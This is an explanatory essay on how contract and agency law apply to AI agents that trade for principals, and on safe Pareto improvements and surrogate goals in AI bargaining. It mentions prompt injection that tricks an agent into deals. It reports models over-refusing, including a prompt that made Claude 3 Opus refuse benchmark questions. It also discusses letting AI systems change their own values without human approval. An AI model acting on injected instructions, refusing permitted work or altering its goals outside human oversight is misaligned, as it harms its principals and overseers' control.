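Suppose Alder privately tells its agent to offer only sales figures, but the agent promises the whole customer database. If the agent were an employee, a court would consider two kinds of authority, both defined in Open Casebook's *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts*. An employee has *actual authority* to take an action if they reasonably believe, based on what the principal has communicated to them, that the principal wants them to take it. They have *apparent authority* if the other side reasonably believes the employee is authorised and that belief is traceable to something the principal said or did.

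An employee who ignored Alder's private limit would have no actual authority. But if Alder had introduced the employee to Birch as its negotiator without mentioning the limit, the employee would probably have apparent authority, and Alder would be bound.

Actual authority is hard to apply to software, because a court can't easily determine what a program reasonably believed. Apparent authority is easier to adapt, since it depends on Birch's beliefs and Alder's conduct. Neither doctrine strictly applies to a tool, although a court might borrow the reasoning. *AI Agents and the Law* (2025) notes that computer scientists have done a lot of work on making agents do what their users want, but much less on what agents owe to the people they deal with, although both are central to agency law.

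Apparent authority would help Birch with the problem of secret prompts, because a limit that Alder never disclosed wouldn't reduce what Alder owes. Alder might still prefer to break its promise and pay.

The Model Law takes a different approach in Article 8, which countries can choose to leave out. Birch can't rely on an action by Alder's agent if Alder couldn't reasonably have expected it and Birch knew, or should have known, that Alder didn't expect it. Alder is still bound by a promise it couldn't have expected if Birch had no reason to know that.

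Article 8 also covers outside interference, such as prompt injection, where someone hides instructions in text that an agent will read. If Birch planted the instructions, it can't claim to have been surprised by the result. If a stranger planted them and the deal looked normal to Birch, Alder would probably bear the loss, because UNCITRAL starts from the principle that a business takes the risk of its own system's output. The likely results for Alder are:

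| What happened | Is Alder bound? |
|---|---|
| The agent accepted poor terms within its instructions | Yes |
| The agent broke a limit that only Alder knew about | Probably, if Alder had presented it as its negotiator |
| The agent broke a limit that Alder had disclosed to Birch | Probably not |
| Birch tricked the agent | Probably not |
| A stranger tricked the agent, and Birch had no reason to suspect it | Probably |
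| A stranger stole Alder's key and sent a promise without using the agent | Probably not, unless the firms had agreed that the key was enough |

The Uniform Act lets an individual who makes a mistake while dealing with someone else's electronic agent cancel the deal if the agent gave them no chance to prevent or correct the mistake. They must report the mistake promptly, return what they received and not have benefited from it. The rule wouldn't help Alder, because Alder is a company and its own agent made the mistake. It might not help an individual in a data deal either, because according to the Act's comments, mere access to information counts as a benefit.

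### A mistake between trading programs

The Singapore Court of Appeal's *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020) shows how a court can apply the law of mistake when no human saw the deal. Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange, and its own software placed most of the orders. In April 2017, a fault cut that software off from outside prices, leaving few orders on the exchange. The exchange then automatically bought ether on behalf of customers who appeared unable to cover their loans. Almost the only offers left came from B2C2, a trading firm whose program was set to ask for 10 bitcoin per ether, about 250 times the normal price, if it couldn't find enough market data.

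Quoine noticed the next day and reversed the trades, although its terms described completed orders as irreversible. B2C2 sued. Quoine argued that the trades were void because the buyers had made a mistake. *Algorithmic Contracts* sets out the ordinary rule that a contract is void if one side was mistaken about a fundamental term and the other side actually knew of the mistake. But two programs had made these trades, so the court had to decide whose knowledge counted.

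The majority looked to the programmer's knowledge. The programs were deterministic, meaning they always gave the same output for the same input, so their behaviour reflected what the programmer had in mind. WongPartnership's *Singapore Court of Appeal Clarifies Application of Unilateral Mistake in Algorithmic Trading* explains that the question was whether B2C2's programmer knew that only someone acting under a mistake would ever accept the offer, and had tried to take advantage of this. The court considered what he knew from when he wrote the program until the trades took place, while the trial judge had considered only what he knew when he wrote it.

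The court found that the programmer had no such knowledge. Asia Law Network points out that the buyers' mistake also concerned how the exchange worked, rather than a term of the contract. Quoine was therefore liable for reversing the trades. One judge, Jonathan Mance, dissented because he thought any reasonable trader would have recognised the price as an obvious error.

Alder should expect similar treatment if it cancels a deal just because its agent agreed to something surprising. But it's harder to apply the court's test to a language model, because no programmer chose the terms it would propose. UNCITRAL considered a rule allowing a user's state of mind to be inferred from the system's design and the circumstances in which the user deployed it, but left the matter to judges.

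Reading the other side's code could also affect whether a deal is binding. If Birch inspected Alder's agent, found a bug that made it accept absurd terms, and then offered those terms, the inspection would be evidence that Birch knew about the mistake. Birch might then lose a deal it could have kept if it hadn't inspected the code.

### A chatbot's wrong answer

*Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024) was a dispute over a false statement by the chatbot on Air Canada's website. After his grandmother died in November 2022, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. It told him he could buy an ordinary ticket and apply for the reduced fare within 90 days. It also linked to a page with the airline's real policy, which didn't allow applications after travel. Moffatt bought the tickets, and the airline refused to refund the difference.

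British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims, understood Air Canada to be suggesting that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The tribunal rejected this and held the airline responsible for everything on its website, whether it came from a chatbot or an ordinary page. It found that the airline hadn't taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate and that Moffatt had reasonably relied on it. It ordered the airline to pay him C$650.88 in damages, or C$812.02 with interest and fees.

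The legal basis was negligent misrepresentation, which doesn't require the chatbot's answer to be part of a contract. Birch could make a similar claim if Alder's agent carelessly overstated the size of Alder's database and Birch relied on that figure. But a small-claims tribunal's decision doesn't bind other courts. Birch, as a company, might also have to show that it checked the figure more carefully than a bereaved passenger would have to.

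### When the builder answers instead

Several parties may influence what Alder's agent does. *Agents Aren't Agents* describes a chain in which one company trains the model, another hosts it and gives it general instructions, a developer adds prompts and tools, and the user provides the task. To decide who "uses" the system under the Model Law, a court can consider who deployed it, who controlled its settings and who benefited. In the data-sharing deal, all three point to Alder. If an airline runs its own booking agent and offers it to passengers, the airline is the user under the Model Law and the passenger is the other party to the contract.

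Birch might still want to sue the agent's developer, especially if Alder has no money. Gabison and Xian (2025) explain in *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems* that in the US, someone harmed by a defective product can sue any company in the supply chain, usually without proving carelessness. But software is partly a service, and someone suing over a service normally has to prove carelessness.

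Product liability mainly covers injuries and damaged property. But Birch has lost the commercial benefit of a deal, and US courts usually leave such losses to contract law. The European Union's new Product Liability Directive counts software as a product from December 2026, but only individuals can claim compensation under it.

Birch will therefore usually sue Alder, and Alder may then sue the developer. The Model Law doesn't affect that claim, but the developer's terms of service may limit it. Suppose the developer releases an update that makes Alder's agent withhold data it has promised, and Alder owes Birch 3. If the terms limit the developer's liability to 0.5, Alder bears the other 2.5, even though it didn't cause the failure. The Future of Privacy Forum's *From Chatbot to Checkout* notes that courts may refuse to enforce terms that put all the responsibility on users. The case for refusing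 is probably stronger when the user is a consumer than when it is a company like Alder.

Gabison and Xian see difficulties with holding either users or developers responsible, because users often can't find or fix an agent's defects and developers can't predict how customers will use it. They recommend that developers and users divide the risk by contract. Alder could also be at fault in its own right if it chose an unsuitable agent or failed to supervise it.

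A builder may face more liability if it takes over a job that the deployer would otherwise do. In *Mobley v. Workday*, a job applicant sued Workday, whose software screens applications for employers. In 2024, a federal court in California let him argue that Workday was the employers' agent and therefore directly liable for discrimination. In 2025, the court gave preliminary approval for a nationwide collective action on age discrimination. Both rulings were procedural and concerned employment law, so they give little guidance on who would be liable for a broken contract.

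### Signed mandates

Payment companies want to know whether a shopper authorised an agent's purchase. According to the Future of Privacy Forum, several new protocols let an agent show a merchant the limits of its authority.

Google's Agent Payments Protocol, published in September 2025, uses "mandates", which are cryptographically signed digital documents. A shopper present at the checkout signs a mandate listing the exact items and their price. A shopper who leaves the agent to buy alone signs one in advance, with conditions such as a maximum price and an expiry date. Another mandate shows the bank or card network that an agent was involved.

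Suppose a shopper signs a mandate for two concert tickets costing up to $200 in total. If the agent pays $180, the merchant has good evidence that the shopper approved the purchase. If the merchant accepts $260, the same mandate is evidence that the merchant knew, or should have known, that the agent had exceeded its authority.

Under the Uniform Act, a mandate would be evidence of attribution but wouldn't create a legal presumption of it. The signature shows that someone used the shopper's key. The shopper could still try to prove that a thief had used it, or that the agent had misdescribed what it was asking the shopper to sign.

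A mandate from Alder would also help Birch prove that the agent had authority to promise the database, but it wouldn't make Alder hand over the data.

### A trial in which people honoured their agents' deals

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) tested whether AI agents could trade on people's behalf. In December 2025, Claude, the company's AI model, briefly interviewed 69 Anthropic employees about what they wanted to buy and sell. Each employee then got a Claude agent with $100 to spend. The agents wrote listings, haggled and closed deals in a chat channel without asking the employees for approval.

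The researchers ran four versions of the market in parallel and told participants only afterwards which one was real. In the real version, the agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000. The employees then met and exchanged the goods, including a snowboard that one buyer's agent had chosen for him even though he already owned the same model.

Anthropic doesn't mention anyone refusing to go through with a deal, but the participants had little reason to refuse. They were volunteers trading with colleagues, and the average deal was worth about $22. Buyers couldn't refuse to pay, because Anthropic gave each person a gift card for $100 plus their sales minus their purchases. Sellers only had to bring the goods. The experiment is therefore weak evidence of whether strangers would honour larger deals that no court would enforce.

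The experiment does show how an agent can bind someone to a worse deal than they could have had. In two of the simulated markets, the researchers randomly assigned each person either Claude Opus 4.5 or the weaker Claude Haiku 4.5. For the same item, an Opus agent got $2.68 more as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer, on average. In one case, Opus sold a broken bicycle for $65 and Haiku sold it to the same buyer for $38. Participants still rated the two models' deals as equally fair. If these had been real contracts, the bicycle's owner would probably have been bound to the $38 sale, because a poor price doesn't count as a mistake in contract law.

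The Uniform Act has covered contracts between electronic agents since 1999, so Anthropic overstates the gap when it concludes that legal frameworks for AI models that transact on people's behalf "simply don't exist yet". But the Act leaves many questions to other law, such as what happens when an outsider tricks an agent.

### What a court cannot do for Birch

Even if a court holds Alder to its agent's promise, it will usually order Alder to pay damages rather than carry out the promise. In the Quoine case, the trial judge declined to order the exchange to return the bitcoin, whose price had risen sharply since the trades, and left B2C2 to claim damages.

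Birch would also have to prove how much Alder's data was worth without having seen it. If Birch can prove only 1.5 of its true loss of 3, Alder keeps 3.5 after cheating and paying damages, which is more than the 3 it would have earned honestly.

Suing over small deals isn't worth the trouble. Moffatt paid C$125 in tribunal fees to recover about C$650, but the mean price in Project Deal was $20.05, and few people would pay a similar fee to recover that. Agents that make thousands of small deals therefore need another way to enforce them, such as escrow.

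Birch may also win a judgment that Alder can't pay. Suppose Alder is a small company that passes its profits to its owners before Birch wins in court, leaving 1 in the company. Cheating then earns Alder and its owners a total of 4, even if Birch is certain to win. Courts can sometimes recover money that a company has moved to avoid its creditors, but this takes more time and money.

The law attributes an agent's promise to whoever uses the agent, but Birch may not know who that is, and so may not know whom to sue. According to the comments on the Uniform Act, an anonymous exchange online may create no legal relationship, and when it does, the main difficulty can be proving who was involved. A signed mandate helps only if Birch can connect the signing key to a real person or company.

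If the agent's principal is itself an AI system, Birch would have to find the person or company using that system. Suing the AI would be pointless because it has no assets, and liability can't deter it, as *AI Agents are not ready* argues. O'Keefe's proposal for law-following agents tries to avoid this problem by making the agents themselves obey the law.

If Alder and Birch were states, Birch probably couldn't take Alder to court unless Alder agreed. The International Court of Justice can hear a dispute only if both states have accepted its jurisdiction. If the loser ignores the judgment, the winner can ask the UN Security Council to act, but any of the five permanent members can veto enforcement. National courts in many countries do hear commercial claims against foreign states, but a winning claimant generally can't seize property that the state uses for public purposes, such as embassies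 and warships.

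## Bargaining through agents given different goals from their principals

States that can't take each other to court may end up settling a dispute by force. Their agents may negotiate first, but the negotiation can fail if neither side backs down. The states, as principals, can limit the damage beforehand by giving their agents goals or options that differ from their own. This helps only if each state believes that the other's agent will act on its new goals and that the other state won't step in.

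### Two countries and a desert

In *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing*, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021) imagine two countries, Aliceland and Bobbesia, that have found oil in the desert between them. Each chooses whether to demand the desert and whether to have an army. If both demand it with armies, they fight a devastating war. A country with an army can invade one without.

| Payoffs (Aliceland, Bobbesia) | Army, demand | Army, refrain | No army, demand | No army, refrain |
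|---|---|---|---|---|
| Army, demand | −5, −5 | 2, 0 | 5, −5 | 5, −5 |
| Army, refrain | 0, 2 | 1, 1 | 5, −5 | 5, −5 |
| No army, demand | −5, 5 | −5, 5 | 1, 1 | 2, 0 |
| No army, refrain | −5, 5 | −5, 5 | 0, 2 | 1, 1 |

Each parliament leaves the decision to a representative, Alice or Bob, whose judgment it trusts more than its own. Raising an army and not using it is better than having no army, whatever the other country does. Alice and Bob will therefore both raise armies, and they may go to war because each hopes the other will back down.

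The parliaments can instead tell Alice and Bob to send the countries' leaders without armies and to treat a clash between the leaders as if it were a war.

| Leaders' choices (Aliceland, Bobbesia) | Payoffs the representatives must act on | Payoffs the countries get |
|---|---|---|
| Demand, demand | −5, −5 | 1, 1 |
| Demand, refrain | 2, 0 | 2, 0 |
| Refrain, demand | 0, 2 | 0, 2 |
| Refrain, refrain | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |

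For the representatives, this game is the same as the armed part of the original. If they would have gone to war, they now both send leaders to demand the desert, and each country gets 1 instead of −5. If Bob would have backed down, he still does. The parliaments don't need to know which would have happened.

Oesterheld and Conitzer call such a change a safe Pareto improvement. Π(*G*) is the outcome when the representatives play a game *G*, and *u* gives the principals' payoffs. A new game *G′* is a safe Pareto improvement on *G* if it is certain that *u*(Π(*G′*)) ≥ *u*(Π(*G*)) for every principal.

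The desert example assumes two things about the representatives: removing options that are always worse does not change how they play, and they play two games the same way if only the names of the options differ. The second assumption would fail if Alice took more risks with leaders than with soldiers because nobody could die with leaders.

The countries could instead try to agree on a division of the desert, but this may fail if each parliament expects its own representative to win. Each then expects 2, and no outcome gives 2 to both. Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026) add in *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* that parties may claim to expect their favourite outcome just to get better terms. A safe Pareto improvement avoids this dispute because it is better for both parties whatever they expect.

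Each country's instructions must apply only if the other's match them. Otherwise, Bobbesia could tell Bob to bring an army. Oesterheld and Conitzer prove that such conditional instructions can be a program equilibrium if ordinary delegation gives each country at least what it could secure against a hostile opponent. But Bobbesia's parliament is outside the program game and can still send an army itself. If it does so after Aliceland has sent only its leader, Bobbesia gets 5 and Aliceland gets −5.

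Suppose the representatives are evenly matched and would go to war with probability *w*. Without the agreement, each country averages 1 − 6*w*. With it, Aliceland averages 1 − 6*c*, where *c* is the probability that Bobbesia secretly sends an army. Aliceland should therefore sign only if it thinks cheating is less likely than war would be without the agreement. If the risk of war is 3%, Aliceland needs to be more than 97% sure that Bobbesia's parliament won't cheat.

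### Playing with tokens

Principals can also get a safe Pareto improvement without changing what their agents want. Sauerberg and Oesterheld use token games, in which the players first commit to take certain real actions depending on which tokens they choose. They then choose the tokens, which are moves with no effect of their own, for example by writing them down and revealing them together.

Their example is a version of Chicken, in which each player can dare or swerve. Player 2 can also concede, which gives player 1 a payoff of 8 and player 2 nothing. Player 2 would normally never concede, because swerving is always better for it.

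| Tokens (player 1, player 2) | Original payoffs | New payoffs | What the players do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dare, dare | −9, −9 | −2, −2 | Both dare with probability 5/12, otherwise both swerve |
| Dare, swerve | 5, 1 | 5, 3 | Player 2 concedes and player 1 pays 3 |
| Swerve, dare | 1, 5 | 3, 5 | Player 2 concedes and player 1 pays 5 |
| Swerve, swerve | 3, 3 | 4, 4 | Player 2 concedes and player 1 pays 4 |

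Each new payoff is half the original plus 2.5, so the players have no reason to choose tokens differently from how they would choose real moves. Sauerberg and Oesterheld found that, in randomly generated games, allowing such payments made safe Pareto improvements substantially more common and more valuable than earlier methods did.

The agents' goals are genuine, but the principals must also act reliably. Once player 2 has conceded, player 1 holds 8 and would rather not pay. An escrow could make the payment automatically. It is harder to make both players dare after an unlucky draw, when each would prefer to swerve.

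*Promises Made, Promises Kept* (2025) studies safe Pareto improvements based on commitments that can be checked afterwards. With tokens, a counterparty can compare the promised action with the actual one without having to read a neural network. But it can only detect a breach after the harm has happened.

### Surrogate goals

A single principal can protect itself from threats by giving its agent a surrogate goal, an added goal meant to draw threats away from what the principal values. *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*, a page from the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group that works on preventing conflict between AI systems, traces the idea to unpublished work by Oesterheld in 2016. Tobias Baumann coined the name in a 2017 blog post.

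*Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues, 2026) uses the example of a threat to run negative advertisements. Suppose Birch threatens to spend $100 on advertisements attacking Alder unless Alder leaves a local market. The advertisements would cost Alder $1,000, and leaving would cost it $400. Alder's agent gives in to 60% of such threats, and Birch carries out the other 40%. Each threat costs Alder an average of 0.6 × 400 + 0.4 × 1,000 = $640.

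Alder makes its agent care as much about Birch burning $100 of its own money as about Birch spending $100 on the advertisements. Birch can then threaten to burn the money instead of buying the advertisements. The agent still gives in 60% of the time, but if it refuses, Alder loses nothing. Alder's average loss falls to $240, while Birch's chance of success and costs stay the same.

If the agent responds equally to both threats, though, Birch has no reason to choose the harmless one. Alder could make its agent slightly less willing to give in to threats of advertising, but this would backfire if Birch didn't understand surrogate goals and threatened advertising anyway. Alder could instead have the agent treat a threat to burn $100 like a threat to spend $110 on advertising. In its 2026 research agenda, the Center on Long-Term Risk suggests adjusting this ratio to compensate a threatener for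 the risk that the surrogate goal isn't real.

Birch might also threaten Alder's original and surrogate goals at once to put more pressure on Alder. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats* recommends a surrogate goal that is unrelated to the original one, so that a single act can't harm both. For example, "prevent murder" would be a bad surrogate for someone who wants to stay alive, because a death threat targets both goals. It may also help if the surrogate goal has no upper limit, because Birch could then make a bigger threat without also threatening the original goal.

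### Whether the threatener believes the agent

Alder itself still doesn't care if Birch burns money. If Alder can overrule its agent, it will want to do so whenever the agent is about to give in to a surrogate threat.

Suppose Birch would earn $300 if Alder left the market. A threat to advertise is worth 0.6 × 300 − 0.4 × 100 = $140 to Birch on average. If Birch thinks there is a 10% chance that Alder would overrule its agent's decision to give in to the surrogate threat, Birch expects that threat to succeed only 54% of the time and to be worth $116. Birch will therefore threaten to advertise. To make the surrogate threat more attractive than the threat to advertise, Alder's agent would have to give in just as readily when Birch threatened to burn only $47. Birch could also threaten Alder's managers directly, since they never adopted the surrogate goal.

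Baumann's *Challenges to implementing surrogate goals* identifies a problem that remains even if Alder never intervenes. People usually infer what an agent values from what it does. For example, an agent that often avoids danger probably wants to survive. But Alder doesn't want its agent to waste resources on preventing money from being burned, so the agent will rarely show any concern about it, and Birch will have less reason to believe that the agent has the surrogate goal.

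Alder could let the agent spend a little on its surrogate goal as evidence, but that would waste some of the benefit. Baumann would prefer AI systems whose goals are transparent to everyone, which would solve the problem, but neural networks aren't yet that readable.

Baumann also worries about private information. If Birch owns an advertising agency and can run the advertisements for $60, it will prefer doing so to burning $100, and Alder may not know this. Making the surrogate threat cheaper for Birch would help, but the cheaper it is, the weaker Alder's bargaining position.

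Another objection is that an agent that really cares about burned money might pursue that goal when nobody is threatening it, for example by campaigning against an artist who burns banknotes. Alder could avoid this by leaving the agent's goals alone and changing only how it handles threats.

### Experiments with language models

Oesterheld and colleagues tested whether language models could treat ordinary threats and threats to burn money alike without changing their behaviour elsewhere. They used GPT-4 to generate 101 scenarios, which they filtered and corrected by hand. Each had an ordinary threat, an equally costly threat to burn money, and a pointless threat, such as spending $100 on baking pineapple pizzas. The model had to decide whether its user should give in. The researchers sampled 20 answers for each scenario to estimate how often the model chose to give in.

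They compared four methods:

- A simple prompt explained surrogate goals and told the model to adopt one.
- Fine-tuning trained the model on examples in which it responded to the surrogate threat as it would to the ordinary one.
- A three-step method used separate prompts to detect a surrogate threat, rewrite it as an ordinary threat, and respond to the rewritten version.
- A variant of the three-step method used a model fine-tuned to do the rewriting.

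The three-step method hides the surrogate threat to burn money from the model that makes the decision, so the model can't refuse on the grounds that burning money is harmless.

The researchers fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on 69 scenarios and tested it on the other 32. Fine-tuning matched the ordinary responses most closely, the three-step method was close behind, and the simple prompt was much worse. The ranking was the same across the models they tested. But GPT-3.5 often refused to rewrite threats, so the three-step method produced results for only 55 of the 101 scenarios with that model.

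To look for side effects, they used another 1,216 scenarios in which the model could prevent money from being burned but nobody was making a threat. They converted the measured differences into approximate changes in how often the model acted to prevent it:

| Method | Approximate change in behaviour |
|---|---|
| Three-step method | At most 1–5%, depending on the model |
| Simple prompt, with written reasoning | Slightly over 5% |
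| Fine-tuning | About 9% |
| Simple prompt, without written reasoning | Over 10% |

The simple prompt also made Claude 3 Opus much worse on some standard tests of ability, apparently because the model refused more questions. GPT-4 did not have this problem. Fine-tuning and the three-step method had little or no effect on these tests. The researchers favour the three-step method overall because it had the fewest side effects.

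The default behaviour in these experiments came partly from detailed instructions. The researchers wrote them to produce more varied and sensible responses, because some models initially refused to give in to any threat and even strong models often gave in to pointless ones. The models named in the paper date from 2023 and 2024, and newer ones might follow the simple prompt better.

The experiments show that an agent can behave as if it had a surrogate goal. They don't test whether a threatener would believe it, because no agent had to choose which threat to make. No principal had the chance to overrule its agent, either. This matters for the three-step method because the surrogate goal is in the code around the model, which Alder could remove in seconds. Birch would have to verify that code as well as the model.

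### Tougher agents once conflict is safer

So far, the principals have chosen their agents as if safe Pareto improvements didn't exist. If Aliceland expects a clash to be harmless, it may prefer a more aggressive representative.

Suppose each parliament can send a normal representative or a hardliner who always demands the desert. Normal representatives give way to hardliners. When two normal representatives meet, each demands the desert one time in six, the rate at which neither would gain by changing.

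| Representatives (Aliceland, Bobbesia) | Payoffs with armies | Payoffs with leaders only |
|---|---|---|
| Normal, normal | 0.83, 0.83 | 1, 1 |
| Hardliner, normal | 2, 0 | 2, 0 |
| Hardliner, hardliner | −5, −5 | 1, 1 |

With armies, sending a hardliner is risky because Bobbesia might send one too. Under the leaders-only agreement, a hardliner always earns Aliceland 1 more than a normal representative would. Bobbesia gets 0 against a hardliner if it has already sent Bob, a normal representative. Without the agreement, Aliceland might not have risked sending a hardliner, in which case Bobbesia would have averaged 0.83. The agreement is safe for any given pair of representatives, but Bobbesia can still lose because the agreement can change whom Aliceland sends.

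If both countries send hardliners, each gets 1, which is still better than 0.83. But hardliners may then be in charge when a dispute arises that the agreement doesn't cover.

The Center on Long-Term Risk proposes two conditions to prevent this. *Participation independence* requires an agent to make the same demand whether or not its counterpart takes part in the safe Pareto improvement. *Foreknowledge independence* requires it to make the same demand it would have made if it had known beforehand that the counterpart wouldn't take part. Aliceland's hardliner satisfies participation independence because he demands the desert either way. But Aliceland violates foreknowledge independence if it chose him only because it expected an agreement.

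The group hasn't settled whether foreknowledge independence is necessary. If it is, Alder may have to give its agent a surrogate goal before making any other bargaining commitments. An agent that already cares about surrogate threats has a reason not to provoke them by demanding too much. But Birch would struggle to check that Alder had followed this order. Alder could choose a model that bargains harder because it expected conflict to do little harm, and Birch couldn't discover that reason from the model's code.

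Some parties might also refuse a safe Pareto improvement, hoping that looking tough will get them a better offer next time. There is no general answer to this yet. But people sometimes replace a dangerous conflict with a safer one, and the Center on Long-Term Risk mentions single combat as a historical precedent.

### When principals would choose a safer fallback

A safe Pareto improvement makes everyone better off if everyone uses it, but each principal still has to decide whether to use it. In *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games*, DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé (2025) study this choice for principals that have beliefs about what the other side will do.

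In one example, two AI assistants have to schedule a meeting. The first slot gives their principals payoffs of 3 and 1, the second gives 1 and 3, and the third gives 1 each. If the assistants choose different slots, there is no meeting and both principals get 0. Each principal thinks the other's program will probably give way to one that always chooses the same slot, so each submits a program that always chooses that principal's favourite. The programs therefore choose different slots, and both principals get 0.

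DiGiovanni and colleagues add a step in which the programs renegotiate with each other, following rules that both can read. A renegotiation program contains a default program and works as follows:

1. If the other program doesn't renegotiate, act as the default program would.
2. Otherwise, work out what the two default programs would do against each other.
3. If that outcome is wasteful and both programs propose the same improvement, carry out the improvement. If they don't, follow the defaults.

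Both assistants could propose the third slot whenever their defaults clash. Each principal can still insist on its favourite slot, but if both do, each now gets 1 instead of 0.

The paper proves that each principal does at least as well by adding renegotiation to whatever program it would otherwise have submitted. If the two programs don't agree on an improvement, the result is the same as before, and if they do, it is at least as good. This assumes the other side won't punish a program for being willing to renegotiate, for example by demanding more.

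The principals might still disagree about which improvement to propose. DiGiovanni and colleagues therefore let each program propose a set of acceptable outcomes, which can depend on the other program. Under similar assumptions, they prove that each principal can expect at least the lowest payoff it would get in any Pareto-optimal outcome. In the scheduling game, that payoff is 1, which a principal gets by giving way completely. Offering the other side this payoff doesn't reward it for being stubborn, because it could have got the same by conceding.

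The guarantee can be worthless when conceding is very bad for the side that concedes. In the desert game, the outcome in which an armed Aliceland invades an unarmed Bobbesia is Pareto-optimal, because any other outcome would be worse for Aliceland. The invasion gives Bobbesia −5, so the theorem guarantees Bobbesia no more than it would get from war. The paper also shows that the guarantee can't be raised in general, because principals may reasonably refuse any improvement beyond it.

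The Center on Long-Term Risk lists several weaknesses in these results. A principal might make higher demands of anyone known to use safe Pareto improvements, without examining their program in detail. One version of the algorithm also offers its fallback unconditionally, which leaves it open to exploitation and needs correcting. The principals must also be able to verify how each other's programs would have responded to different programs, which is difficult when the programs are neural networks. Like the earlier results on program games, the theorems assume that Alder will honour what its program returns.

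### Demands that neither side can withdraw

Most of the problems in this section arise because principals can still change course. But binding commitments can also be dangerous if the parties make them too early. The Center on Long-Term Risk describes two AI systems that can each lock a successor into demanding 60% of a disputed resource. Each needs some time to verify the other's commitment. If both lock in their demands before seeing the other's, the demands add up to 120%, and neither successor can back down.

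If each system commits at a random moment within the same hour and verification takes six minutes, the chance that they commit less than six minutes apart is 1 − 0.9² = 19%. Otherwise, the later one can see the other's demand and settle for 40%. Both therefore have a reason to commit early, so they would probably commit closer together than random timing suggests.

A system could promise to withdraw its demand if the other system made an incompatible one. But the other system could then demand 60%, because the first would withdraw. Each may therefore prefer a demand it can't withdraw.

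A safe Pareto improvement would leave both demands at 60% but make the clash less destructive. For example, the systems could commit to accepting the result of a simulated war. Each would have to include this fallback when it locked in its demand, because a successor that can't change its commitments can't add it later.

The Center on Long-Term Risk thinks advanced AI systems will probably use safe Pareto improvements by default, but worries that earlier systems or their developers will accidentally rule them out. Its 2026 agenda proposes tests for when current models recommend irreversible commitments without considering safer alternatives, or misunderstand those alternatives when they do consider them. The researchers will then test whether simple measures help, such as giving a model material about safe Pareto improvements. They acknowledge that results from today's models may not apply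 to future ones, and that such measures could backfire by delaying useful commitments.

They also plan to study which early decisions would make safe Pareto improvements impossible or unattractive, and to develop benchmarks for how well AI systems can help with this research. They hope this work will produce a checklist of risks and an argument they can present to AI companies for taking low-effort precautions.

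One such precaution is an exception to rules against AI systems changing their own values. A developer might reasonably forbid such changes without human approval, but then a system could never adopt a surrogate goal if a war had killed everyone who could approve it. The Center on Long-Term Risk suggests allowing surrogate goals when humans cannot be consulted, and thinks this would add very little risk of misalignment. The low risk depends on the system judging honestly whether a new goal is really a surrogate and whether humans are out of reach. The exception would also let the system's goals change after a counterparty had inspected them.
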